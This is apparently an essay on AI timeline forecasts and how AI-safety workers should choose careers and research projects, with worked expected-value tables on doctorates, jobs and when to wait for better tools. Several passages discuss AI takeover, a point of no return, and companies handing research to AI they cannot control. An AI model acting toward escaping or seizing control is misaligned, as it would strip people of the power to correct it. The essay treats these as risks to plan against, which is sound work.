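Another large disagreement, and a real one, is about the step from automating AI research to automating all desk work. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that the AI Futures Project treats this step as one more research milestone, so that any sign of faster AI research also counts as a sign of early superintelligence. People with long timelines usually deny that link because they expect AI to need data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the automated researchers are. METR's report on Anthropic covers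 only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about the later step. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings.

People who want to influence how AI turns out need their work to take effect before the point of no return. A method for controlling AI may still be useful if it is ready a year after AI has taken over all coding, but not if it is ready a month after people have lost the power to apply it. Automated coding and automated research matter to these people mainly as warnings that the point of no return is approaching.

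Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the point of no return from other milestones, including visible AI takeover, which might come later. The point of no return might come before AI can do all desk work, if a company hands its research to AI that it can't control, or long afterwards, if people build very capable AI and keep it under control. Almost nobody publishes a date for it. Mowshowitz considers passing it in 2027 unlikely but a realistic possibility. Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, well below the one-in-three chance Christiano gave for superintelligence in the same period.

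Ord's milestone is a workable substitute. It is the arrival of AI that could take over if it had the wrong goals and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord chose it because events would probably disrupt any plan meant to produce results after that point. A household thinking about wages and savings would find it more useful to know when AI will widely affect the economy, which could be before or after the loss of human control.

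### One team's revisions

The AI Futures Project is a good test of how stable forecasts are, because it publishes numbers and regularly revises them. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), released in April 2025, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many people read the title as a prediction. The team later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year, but that its median dates were later. Both can be true because the distribution has a long tail, so most of the probability falls after 2027 even though no other single year is as likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out, and his co-authors' medians were later still.

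After that, the dates moved later and then earlier again. At the time of *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. That milestone is slightly stronger than the Automated Coder the project now uses.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
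| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in nearly four years. By August 2026 he expected one in 15 months. Someone who began a three-year project in January 2026, confident of finishing before Kokotajlo's date, would have learned in August that the project was due to end more than a year after the new date.

The November update brought an even larger change. It gave no new medians for an Automated Coder, but all its authors now thought that AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027. That is a harder milestone than automated coding, which Lifland in August had not expected until 2030. The main cause of the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive of the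 three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The team investigated why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

A forecast date that can move by two years in three months is a poor basis for a decision that takes five years to carry out. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself, because forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. This team has moved its date both earlier and later.

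The near-term predictions in the AI 2027 scenario have held up better than its arrival dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the team's estimate was 70–90%. At the 65% pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid 2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

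The team scored its own forecast, and the score depends on which measures are included. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the speed-up that AI gives to research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, had reached only 17% of the prediction. The reply was that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario was less accurate on politics. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid 2026, and the team thinks it would have heard by now if that had happened.

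### Why the dates move so much

A date can shift by years because forecasters have to guess some of the numbers behind it. Kokotajlo's April revision rested partly on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. He cut this to one-year tasks after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he then estimated, that change alone removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about six months.

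The August update introduced a simpler method. Let U be the number of times faster that AI makes programmers today, and A the number at which an Automated Coder arrives. If U−1 doubles every d months, then

months until an Automated Coder = d × log₂((A−1)/(U−1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were U = 2, A = 20 and d = 5. U−1 then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. (The November 2027 date came from a fuller model and some further judgement.) Changing one guess at a time gives quite different answers:

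| Speed-up today (U) | Doubling time (d) | Where the changed guess comes from | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | Trend in surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | Average answer of Anthropic's staff in April | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Lowest estimate in a METR study, probably too low | Spring 2030 |

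Estimates of today's speed-up vary enough to move the forecast arrival date by two and a half years. Better measurement could narrow that range, since the speed-up is already happening. It would help less with A, because nobody has yet seen an Automated Coder.

Three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue, gave similar dates in August, which Lifland and colleagues found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did look at results from the simple speed-up method before settling his inputs for it. In November, after METR's report, the project's methods gave central dates for automated research from February 2027 to mid 2028.

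### Incentives and shared sources

Several forecasters work for organisations that gain when people expect superhuman AI soon. Clark's company was preparing to sell shares to the public within months of his forecast, and investors pay more for a company that seems close to superhuman AI. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board. Groups that warn about AI may also find it easier to raise money and attract attention if the danger looks near. These incentives are reasons for caution, but a forecaster's employer doesn't determine what they believe. Erdil, for example, works at Google DeepMind, and his median date is the latest in the table.

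The forecasters' shared sources are a bigger problem than money. METR's report was the largest influence on the AI Futures Project's November update, and Patel puts it first among the evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay that announced his change of mind. Häggström (2026) says in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that timelines were already shortening and that Christiano's interview with Patel added to this. Within the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time for coding speed-up partly out of deference to Lifland and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. All these people moved to earlier dates in the same month, but their changes are not independent evidence. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution at Anthropic, many of them are wrong for the same reason.

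Tadepalli calls the reaction to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric" and cites evidence on the other side. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. His earlier explanation of METR's result had used a figure of seven times. Google DeepMind has also caught up in public models, although outsiders had thought its internal AI was weaker. That is hard to explain if better internal AI now determines which company leads.

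People outside this circle have a worse record of forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated its pace, and what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18.

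The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier, from a median of 2045 for the automation of remote work to 2040 for full automation. The average Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years.

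Todd's comparison is a good reason not to dismiss early forecasts as hype, but it doesn't show that the arrival dates are right. It mostly covers test scores and revenue over a year or two, and a forecaster can be right about both but wrong about whether AI can do the last and hardest parts of research. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but Todd notes that they correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects matters to anyone whose plans depend on wide effects.

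### The case for a broad distribution

Ord concludes from this disagreement that planners should have *broad* timelines, which spread the probability over many years, rather than short or long ones. His own 80% range runs from three years to 100.

Ord gives two arguments against settling on a narrow range of dates. Experts who know the evidence well still disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone whose forecast falls outside it is mistaken. The experts' own distributions are also much wider than their headline dates suggest. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that could do all desk work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Clark's forecast is also spread out, though less widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement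 could outpace the humans* reports that he gave a 30% chance of AI building its own successor by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, which leaves about 30% for 2028 and 40% for later or never.

Forecasters often widen the range their own models produce. Brendan Halstead, third author of the August update, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the AI Futures Project's model. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of. In the comments on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, another forecaster corrected a description of their views and admitted that those views "aren't that stable on reflection".

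Revised forecasts have also stayed within earlier wide ranges even when they moved away from the earlier medians. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a median of January 2030. His November forecast of automated research in 2027 would have surprised anyone who looked only at the median, but 2027 was near the early end of the range. Anyone who had planned around the median would have needed a new plan in November, whereas a plan that allowed for the whole range would have needed only adjustment.

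A weakness of Ord's argument from disagreement is that it depends on whose opinions count. The researchers who expected a result like the Millennium Prize solution to come in 2054 were experts too, and giving them equal weight would have made a forecast worse. Ord also wrote before METR's report and most of the year's mathematical results. Both points are reasons to put more probability on early dates than Ord did, but neither justifies a narrow range. Even after the November update, forecasters at the AI Futures Project left a 35–65% chance that AI would *not* be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

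A broad distribution doesn't justify planning for whichever date one prefers. Ord compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that outcome credible. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they may not agree until the event has begun. Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Few single projects can meet both requirements, but a person with several projects, or a field with many people, can cover both early and late dates.

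### An illustrative distribution

Comparing plans requires definite numbers, so the examples use the following illustrative split. It is not a forecast, and no formula produced it.

| Superhuman AI arrives | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 40% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 35% |
| 2040 or later, or never | 25% |

For simplicity, it assumes that the chance to influence the outcome ends about when superhuman AI arrives. If the 35% is spread evenly over the 2030s, the median falls in late 2032. Kokotajlo would put more than half of the probability before 2029, and Erdil would put about half in 2040 or later. In early 2026, Ord gave a one-in-five chance of arrival in the next five years.

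Readers who think the split puts arrival too early can move 20 points from the first row to the last, which gives 20%, 35% and 45%. Moving 20 points the other way, for readers who think it too late, gives 60%, 35% and 5%. If the same plan comes out best in all three versions, a reader can choose it without knowing whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right. The split also has to change as time passes. If 2030 begins without superhuman AI, the first row falls from 40% to zero, and the remaining rows become 58% for the 2030s and 42% for later or never.

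## Should a career be built for the near date or the far one?

People who want to influence how AI turns out can start useful work now, or they can first spend years building *career capital* (skills, credentials, contacts and reputation) so that they can achieve more later. Career capital helps only if enough time remains to use it.

A doctorate is the hardest case because it takes so long. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives a range of three to seven years, depending on the country. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, advises against starting one. Fortune quotes him as saying, "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD." He seems to mean that the field's problems will have been solved by then. His advice would be good if the early date were certain, but if it is only fairly likely, the answer depends on how much a doctorate would add if there turned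 out to be time to use it.

### A job now or a doctorate

Suppose a graduate can take a junior job in AI safety now, or do a five-year doctorate and then work on the same problems with more skill. The table uses the illustrative 40/35/25 split of arrival dates. The payoffs measure the good done before superhuman AI arrives, in invented units.

| Superhuman AI arrives | Probability | Start now | Five-year doctorate |
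|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 40% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2030 to 2039 | 35% | 3 | 6 |
| 2040 or later, or never | 25% | 2 | 8 |
| **Expected value** | | **3.55** | **4.3** |

Taking the job now is worth less if AI arrives later, because other people would eventually do much of the same early work and some of it would go out of date. The doctorate is worth little if AI arrives before 2030, because the student would still be learning. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives an expected value of 3.55 for the job and 4.3 for the doctorate. The doctorate is about a fifth higher, even though it is nearly useless in the most likely of the three periods.

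To find the break-even point, let p be the chance of arrival before 2030, and keep the two later periods in the ratio 35 to 25. If AI doesn't arrive early, the job is then worth 2.58 on average and the doctorate 6.83. The two options tie when

5p + 2.58(1−p) = 0.5p + 6.83(1−p)

which gives p ≈ 49%. Kokotajlo, who puts more than half of the probability before 2029, should take the job. Erdil, at about 20%, should do the doctorate. They could agree on every payoff and still choose differently.

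The payoffs matter as much as the forecast, though, and are much harder to estimate. With the probabilities held at 40/35/25, the job comes out ahead if its early payoff is 7 instead of 5, or if the doctorate is worth less than about 3.9 in the 2030s. Neither change would be surprising. A doctorate begun now ends in late 2031, and under the illustrative split there is a 47% chance that superhuman AI will have arrived by then. The 6 in the middle row is therefore an average that includes students who don't finish before it arrives, so the others must average about 7.4.

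The example also undervalues both options. Doctoral students publish papers before they graduate, and they can leave if the early date starts to look likely. If that raises the doctorate's early payoff from 0.5 to 2, the break-even probability rises to 59%, and someone with Kokotajlo's forecast might reasonably enrol. But people also learn in jobs. If a few years of practice made the job worth 5 in every period, it would beat the doctorate's original value of 4.3.

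*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that jobs can be the better place to learn. Doctoral projects last months or years, so students find out slowly whether their work was any good, and they may see a supervisor only once a week. Companies and non-profits usually offer more frequent feedback. The post grants that a great mentor matters more than any of this, and some doctoral students have one.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* goes further, advising people to think mainly about how well a particular doctorate suits them. The example supports this. If a student is so well suited to research that all the doctorate's payoffs double, the break-even probability rises from 49% to 73%. If the student is badly suited and the payoffs halve, it falls to 15%. That range is wider than the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, so a student who spends much more time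 studying timelines than choosing a supervisor is probably dividing that time badly.

### How much training has to add

A rougher test needs no probabilities. If a person has T years left in which to do useful work and spends t of them training, producing nothing meanwhile, the training pays off only if it multiplies their yearly output by more than

T/(T−t)

| Years left | Gain needed from one year of training | Gain needed from a five-year doctorate |
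|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 10 | 1.11 times | 2 times |
| 20 | 1.05 times | 1.33 times |

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses a similar example in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says that a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost time in roughly four or five years, so it is worth doing even with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too optimistic. Recovering the lost output takes five years after the training, or six in all, so someone with only five years left would need a 25% gain to break even. His broader point does not depend on this example, because he thinks many people can gain much more than 20% by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy, and either can often take about a year.

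Todd also recommends a longer planning horizon than most AI forecasts suggest. He counts the time until a person's most useful years, and those years needn't end when artificial general intelligence arrives. If AI then takes a decade to transform the world, important work may remain throughout that decade. He suggests everyone plan at least five to ten years ahead. With a ten-year horizon, a doctorate has to double a person's output to be worthwhile, which is plausible for someone who can't do research without one and unlikely for an experienced engineer.

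The near date gives students who have already decided to stay little reason to choose one skill over another. The MIT economist Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, points out to his doctoral students that if AI comes to do all intellectual tasks better than people, almost any skill they acquire now will have a low return. They should therefore choose skills for the cases in which AI still has weaknesses, perhaps in judgement and the selection of problems, and meanwhile learn to use it well and catch its mistakes. Andrews declines to advise on whether to stay. The near date matters a great deal for that decision, because if it proves right, the whole investment may be wasted.

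### Do early dates deserve extra weight?

Some people think the early date should get more weight than its probability alone would give it. If superhuman AI arrives in 2028, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them will matter more than they would in 2045, after governments and universities have had two decades to build up expertise. The danger may also be greater if it arrives early, so there would be more of it to reduce. People who accept this argument act as if the date were near, and expect to find something else useful to do if it isn't.

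In the worked example, the extra weight doesn't have to be large. The job beats the doctorate if each unit of good done in the early period counts more than 1.42 times as much as a unit done later. But adding this weight may count the same thing twice. The job's payoff already falls from 5 to 2, partly because the field will be more crowded later, so only a reader who thinks this fall is too small should add the weight.

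Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) sets out the case for the far date. It compares how much good a given effort could do if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. More time allows people to raise money, train researchers and work out which problems matter. It also gives institutions a better chance of coping with the other problems powerful AI brings, such as a handful of people gaining control of most of the world's resources.

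That second point affects the value of preventing an AI takeover, because a takeover is a greater loss if the future would otherwise have gone well. The note estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. At the top of that range, someone would have to cut the risk of takeover by more than 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 case. The estimate is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because the authors expect authoritarian governments to have more influence. These are judgements about politics decades ahead, and the authors call the piece a rough research note.

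Its conclusions depend on what a person has to offer. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject can plausibly clear the 1.5-point bar, so they should give more weight to early dates. Funders should give more weight to later dates, because a field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, however urgent the problem. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, may have the most influence if the date is more than ten years away.

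People who prepare for superhuman AI in 2028 and turn out to be wrong still have their skills and colleagues in 2032, and can work on whatever the problem has become. But someone still in training when it arrives may never get to use what they learned. This is a good reason to favour early work when two options are otherwise close. Some work aimed at the later date can't wait until that date looks certain, though, because an organisation that needs ten years to grow has to start ten years ahead.

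### How the best kind of work changes with time

In 2014, the same reasoning led to nearly the opposite advice. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that direct research on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters is usually better done late, close to the danger, while building up general resources is better done early.

The reason to delay research is what Ord calls nearsightedness. A researcher may spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

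Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Correcting a field's direction does more good the sooner it happens, and a person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. New recruits bring in others, and Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting early might yield a hundred hours of work later. He also thought an early start may help research with many stages that must be done in order, but he was least sure how much this mattered.

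Ord therefore recommended starting with recruitment and setting a direction, then building flexible resources such as money and influence, and then doing specialist technical work. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Even on that schedule, the first decade, set aside mainly for the early stages, ended in 2024. If superhuman AI arrives before 2030, there is time only for the last stage. If it arrives in the 2040s, there is still time for every stage, and the case for building general resources first is nearly as good as it was in 2014.

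A doctorate mixes the two kinds of work. The research skills are an investment that carries over to new problems, but the thesis topic is a bet on what will matter in 2031. Someone who chooses a doctorate because the date may be far off should therefore care more about the skills than the topic.

People who specialise early can benefit from it even if their first research turns out to be useless. In 2016, Todd published a short call for people to work on AI. Those who did so are now often senior figures in the non-profits, government bodies and research teams that deal with it, and he almost wishes he had taken his own advice sooner. They got those positions by joining before the field grew, whatever became of their first papers. People who moved early and got nowhere are harder to find, so these successes may not be typical.

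### Graduates and senior officials

Todd bases his current advice on three scenarios, which he described in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026. In the first, AI companies automate their research within a couple of years and reach general-purpose AI around 2028 to 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods run out and progress stalls, potentially for several decades. He gave no probabilities, and METR's report on Anthropic, which made the first scenario look more likely, came out five months later.

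Todd thinks people should choose which scenario to bet on according to how much more they could achieve by waiting. A first-year student may not have graduated by 2029 and can do little in the short-term scenario. After ten years of working their way up in government, the same person might help 10 or 100 times as much. A senior official already has that influence and wouldn't gain nearly as much from another decade. So young people should generally aim at the medium-term scenario, while established people can concentrate on the short-term one.

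He argues that a person's ability to help rises over time while the value of each extra person falls, and that the best year to aim for is where the two curves cross. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the crossing point depends on the units used for each curve. The best year is the one that maximizes the product of the person's ability, the value of an extra person with that ability, and the chance that there is still time to act.

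The product can be estimated for the student who spends ten years in government. On the illustrative split, the chance that superhuman AI has not arrived by the end of 2036 is about 36%. According to the Forethought note, the effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field came, has grown by 10–25% a year. If AI safety grows at the same rate, it will be between 2.6 and 9.3 times its present size after ten years. The table compares a year of work after the decade with a year of work now, which counts as 1, on the assumption that the value of an extra person falls in proportion to the field's growth.

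| Gain in ability over ten years | Field grows 10% a year | Field grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 times | 14 | 3.8 |

A hundredfold gain makes the long route worthwhile whether the field grows slowly or quickly, but a tenfold gain is enough only if it grows slowly. Todd presented both figures as guesses, and the answer depends on which is closer to the truth. In a forum comment, he put the possible gain from investing in career capital, organisations or movements at about tenfold, and said that this "can easily offset" the chance of being too late. It does here, since 10 × 36% is 3.6, but it may not also offset rapid growth in the field.

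Junior government staff can do useful work while they rise, an advantage over a doctorate that the table leaves out. Some questions in AI policy are also so new that a newcomer can catch up with the experts within a year or so. For policy, then, the near and far plans begin with the same job. They diverge later, when the person has to choose between a post that matters this year and one that leads to promotion.

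Todd thinks people can move into AI jobs in policy, communications or operations in a couple of months, even without a background in the subject. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, summarises the steps he recommends and points to "How to get into AI safety in 3 months", a guide by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours. The steps begin with 11 essential readings and an introductory course. Newcomers then decide whether they best suit running organisations, policy and communications, or technical research, and ask people where they want to work what would make them the best candidate three months from now. They also apply widely and complete one real piece of work to show employers.

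Three months of training makes sense on almost any timeline. By the formula for training, someone with only two years left would need a gain of 14% to justify it. Whether the training leads to a job is uncertain. An organisation that advises people to enter a field hears more from those who succeeded, and a candidate with no relevant experience may need an intermediate job first.

### Plans with a fallback

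A plan passes Mowshowitz's test only if it can work in the time that may be left and includes a fallback in case 2027 ends without superhuman AI. He adds that governments or companies might deliberately slow AI down, which is another reason to have a fallback.

A student who intends to do nothing useful until graduating in 2031 fails the first half of Mowshowitz's test, and someone who abandons a nearly finished degree and spends all their savings on a one-year campaign fails the second. Applied strictly, the test would also rule out some good bets. Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a book that takes five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance that AI transforms the world before then at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Writing it may still be the best thing its author could do, even though it fails the first half of the test.

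Under the illustrative split, a five-year project keeps 53% of its value, so it has to be nearly twice as good as one that pays off immediately. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He also says that the extra value of working on AI safety while few others do can outweigh the risk of finishing late. If early dates are more likely than Ord thinks, the long option should remain the best less than half the time.

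The test is more useful for improving a plan than for rejecting one. The graduate in the worked example has a third option: take the job now and begin a doctorate in 2030 if superhuman AI has not arrived. This plan is worth the full 5 units in the early period. Suppose it is worth 4 in the 2030s, when the doctorate would often come too late, and 7 after that. The next table compares all three plans under the illustrative split and the two alternatives that move 20 points between the first and last periods.

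| Plan | 20/35/45 | 40/35/25 | 60/35/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now and never retrain | 2.95 | 3.55 | 4.15 |
| Doctorate now | 5.80 | 4.30 | 2.80 |
| Start now, doctorate in 2030 if there is still time | 5.55 | 5.15 | 4.75 |

The third plan has the highest value on two of the splits and is a close second on the other, so a graduate could choose it without deciding whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right. Its weakness is that people may not go back. By 2030 the graduate could have a mortgage, a child and a salary that no doctoral stipend will match. If only half of those who intend to return do so, the plan's value on the middle split falls to 4.35, almost the same as doing the doctorate now. Keeping in touch with a possible supervisor and living on less than a full salary would make the return more likely.

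A student already two or three years into a doctorate faces a different choice, because less of the degree remains and the years already spent can't be recovered. To break even, two more years of training must raise the student's yearly output by only 25% if there are ten years left, or 50% if there are six. Students near the end should therefore usually finish, unless they have an unusually good job offer that they can't postpone.

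### The cost of exaggerated forecasts

Forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive soon can do harm if people respond by giving up. In *Don't Believe The Hype!*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng describes an email from an 18-year-old preparing for college, who feared that AI would be so good by graduation that no meaningful work would be left. Ng replied that there would be plenty for decades. He argues that hype is keeping some young people out of AI, and others from learning to code, at what he considers the best time ever to join the field.

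Ng believes that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is "decades away or longer", which would put it later than even Erdil's median. His evidence is that AI still needs a lot of custom engineering to do ordinary office tasks, such as screening job applications. He describes AI's weaknesses at those tasks fairly, but the argument for an early date rests on AI's ability to do AI research. He also gives no figures for how many people the forecasts have discouraged from working in AI. Some of the same forecasts have persuaded people to enter AI safety, and the net effect is unknown.

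Ng's objection to despair doesn't depend on his forecast. Under the illustrative split, a student who starts college in autumn 2027 and graduates in mid-2031 has about a 55% chance of finishing before superhuman AI arrives. Ng's promise of decades of work is too confident, but the student's conclusion that it is too late to contribute is worse. Someone who gives up for that reason gets nothing in any of the three periods, and so does worse than someone who takes the job or the doctorate.

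## Which research is worth starting when AI may soon do research itself?

Someone who has decided to do research, whether in a job or a doctorate, still has to choose a project, and a better AI model may be able to do the same work cheaply before the project ends. Sohl-Dickstein discussed this choice in his 2025 talk at MIT. He considered what researchers should do if they had only two to five years left to contribute intellectually. Besides finishing each project before AI improves substantially, he gave them three rules:

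- Choose a project that will work better as models become larger and more intelligent.
- Avoid anything that larger models will solve by themselves.
- Try to change the path that later work follows, instead of bringing one result slightly forward.

The first two rules come from Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which observes that general methods that can use more computing power eventually work best. Researchers at top universities once spent whole careers hand-designing the features a program should look for in an image. Then larger models trained on more data made that work irrelevant. Work on a basic dataset stays useful longer, because a stronger model can get more out of the data.

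Email illustrates the rule about changing the path of later work. Around 1980, two scientists proposed a standard email protocol, so anyone can now email anyone else. Nobody proposed one for chat until a decade later, and people can still usually message only those who use the same app.

Parts of Sohl-Dickstein's advice can conflict. The need to finish quickly favours targeted work in fairly large teams, and he said this probably discourages open-ended exploration, which he called "horrifying". But he also told his audience to do something weirder than whatever they were working on, because unusual ideas are more likely to change the path of later work. An unusual project can meet both aims if researchers can tell early on whether it will work.

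### The five-part rubric

To compare particular projects, Sohl-Dickstein asks five questions, which he says are only partly about artificial general intelligence:

1. Positive impact: how much good would the project do if it worked perfectly, and would it still matter by the time it was finished?
2. The bitter lesson: will more computing power and more intelligent models make the work more valuable or less?
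3. Opportunity cost: how much time and effort will it take, how much of that would be reusable after a failure, and how soon will there be a sign of success?
4. Comparative advantage: does this researcher have the right expertise, collaborators, data or computing power? He is suspicious of people who think their advantage is a new idea, because ideas are rarely new and the difference is almost always in the execution.
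5. Redundancy: how many other people are doing the same thing in roughly the same way?

He thinks people neglect the last question most. He takes it as a bad sign if everyone who hears about a project calls it a good idea, because ten other people are probably doing it already. He therefore thinks that publishing first in a crowded race is wasted effort.

That is too strong as a general rule. Getting a safety method one month earlier could matter a great deal if only 24 months remain, and two groups working independently can catch each other's mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein himself makes an exception for industry, where a company sometimes has to do what others are also doing. But the question becomes more important if future AI counts among the competitors, because a project that nobody else is attempting is still redundant if next year's model can finish it in a couple of days.

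### When does waiting pay?

Sohl-Dickstein warned his audience against spending two years on a project that they could have done in three days by starting two years later. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out the mathematics behind this warning in their 1999 paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, which shows when astronomers should put off a long calculation and buy a faster computer later.

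Suppose a project takes W months with today's tools, and the speed of the tools doubles every d months. Someone who waits s months, then does the whole project with the tools available at that point, finishes after

s + W × 2^(−s/d) months

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. At the start, the second term shrinks by W × ln 2/d months for each month of waiting, so waiting pays only if W is greater than d/ln 2, or about 1.44d. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computing speed doubled every 18 months, which gave a threshold of 26 months. For a longer project, the best wait is

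s = 1.44d × ln(W/1.44d)

For example, if a project needs 36 months with today's tools and their speed doubles every 12 months, the best plan is to wait 12.7 months. The work then takes 17.3 months and ends at month 30, six months sooner than if it had started immediately.

This works for astronomers who buy one computer and keep it, but AI researchers can switch to each new model as it comes out. Their speed at time t is then 2^(t/d) times today's, and adding up the work done at that rising speed gives a finishing time of

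t = d × log₂(1 + W/1.44d)

With upgrades, the 36-month project takes 19.5 months if it starts now. If it starts a year late, it ends at month 24.3. Waiting never makes the project finish sooner, but starting a year earlier gains only about five months. In that first year, the early starter does work that would take 17.3 months at today's speed. The late starter has to do the same amount of work at the end, when the tools are three to four times as fast.

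| Work needed with today's tools | Finish if started now | Finish if started in a year | Gain from the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 5.2 | Month 14.8 | About 10 months |
| 36 months | Month 19.5 | Month 24.3 | About 5 months |
| 120 months | Month 35.9 | Month 37.9 | About 2 months |

An early start also takes more work. On the 36-month project, the early starter works for 19.5 months and the late starter for 12.3, so getting the result five months sooner takes about seven extra months of work. The extra work is worthwhile if the result is urgent, but not if the researcher has something better to do in the meantime.

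Sohl-Dickstein's example also changes if researchers can upgrade their tools as they work. For a two-year wait to turn two years of work into three days, tools must become about 240 times as fast, which means doubling in speed about every three months. At that rate, someone who started immediately and kept upgrading would finish in about eight months. Waiting would save nearly all of that work but delay the result by about 16 months.

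Nobody knows the value of d. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities at about four months, but a model that is twice as capable doesn't make a whole project twice as fast. The doubling may also stop. *Simulations* (2012), which presents the same problem as a race between research groups, points out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

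The formula also assumes that better tools speed up every part of a project equally. A study that follows people for a year takes a year however good the AI is, so delaying it gains nothing. A researcher whose project includes both a study like this and coding, which better tools can speed up, should start the study now and leave the coding until later.

### Handing safety research to AI

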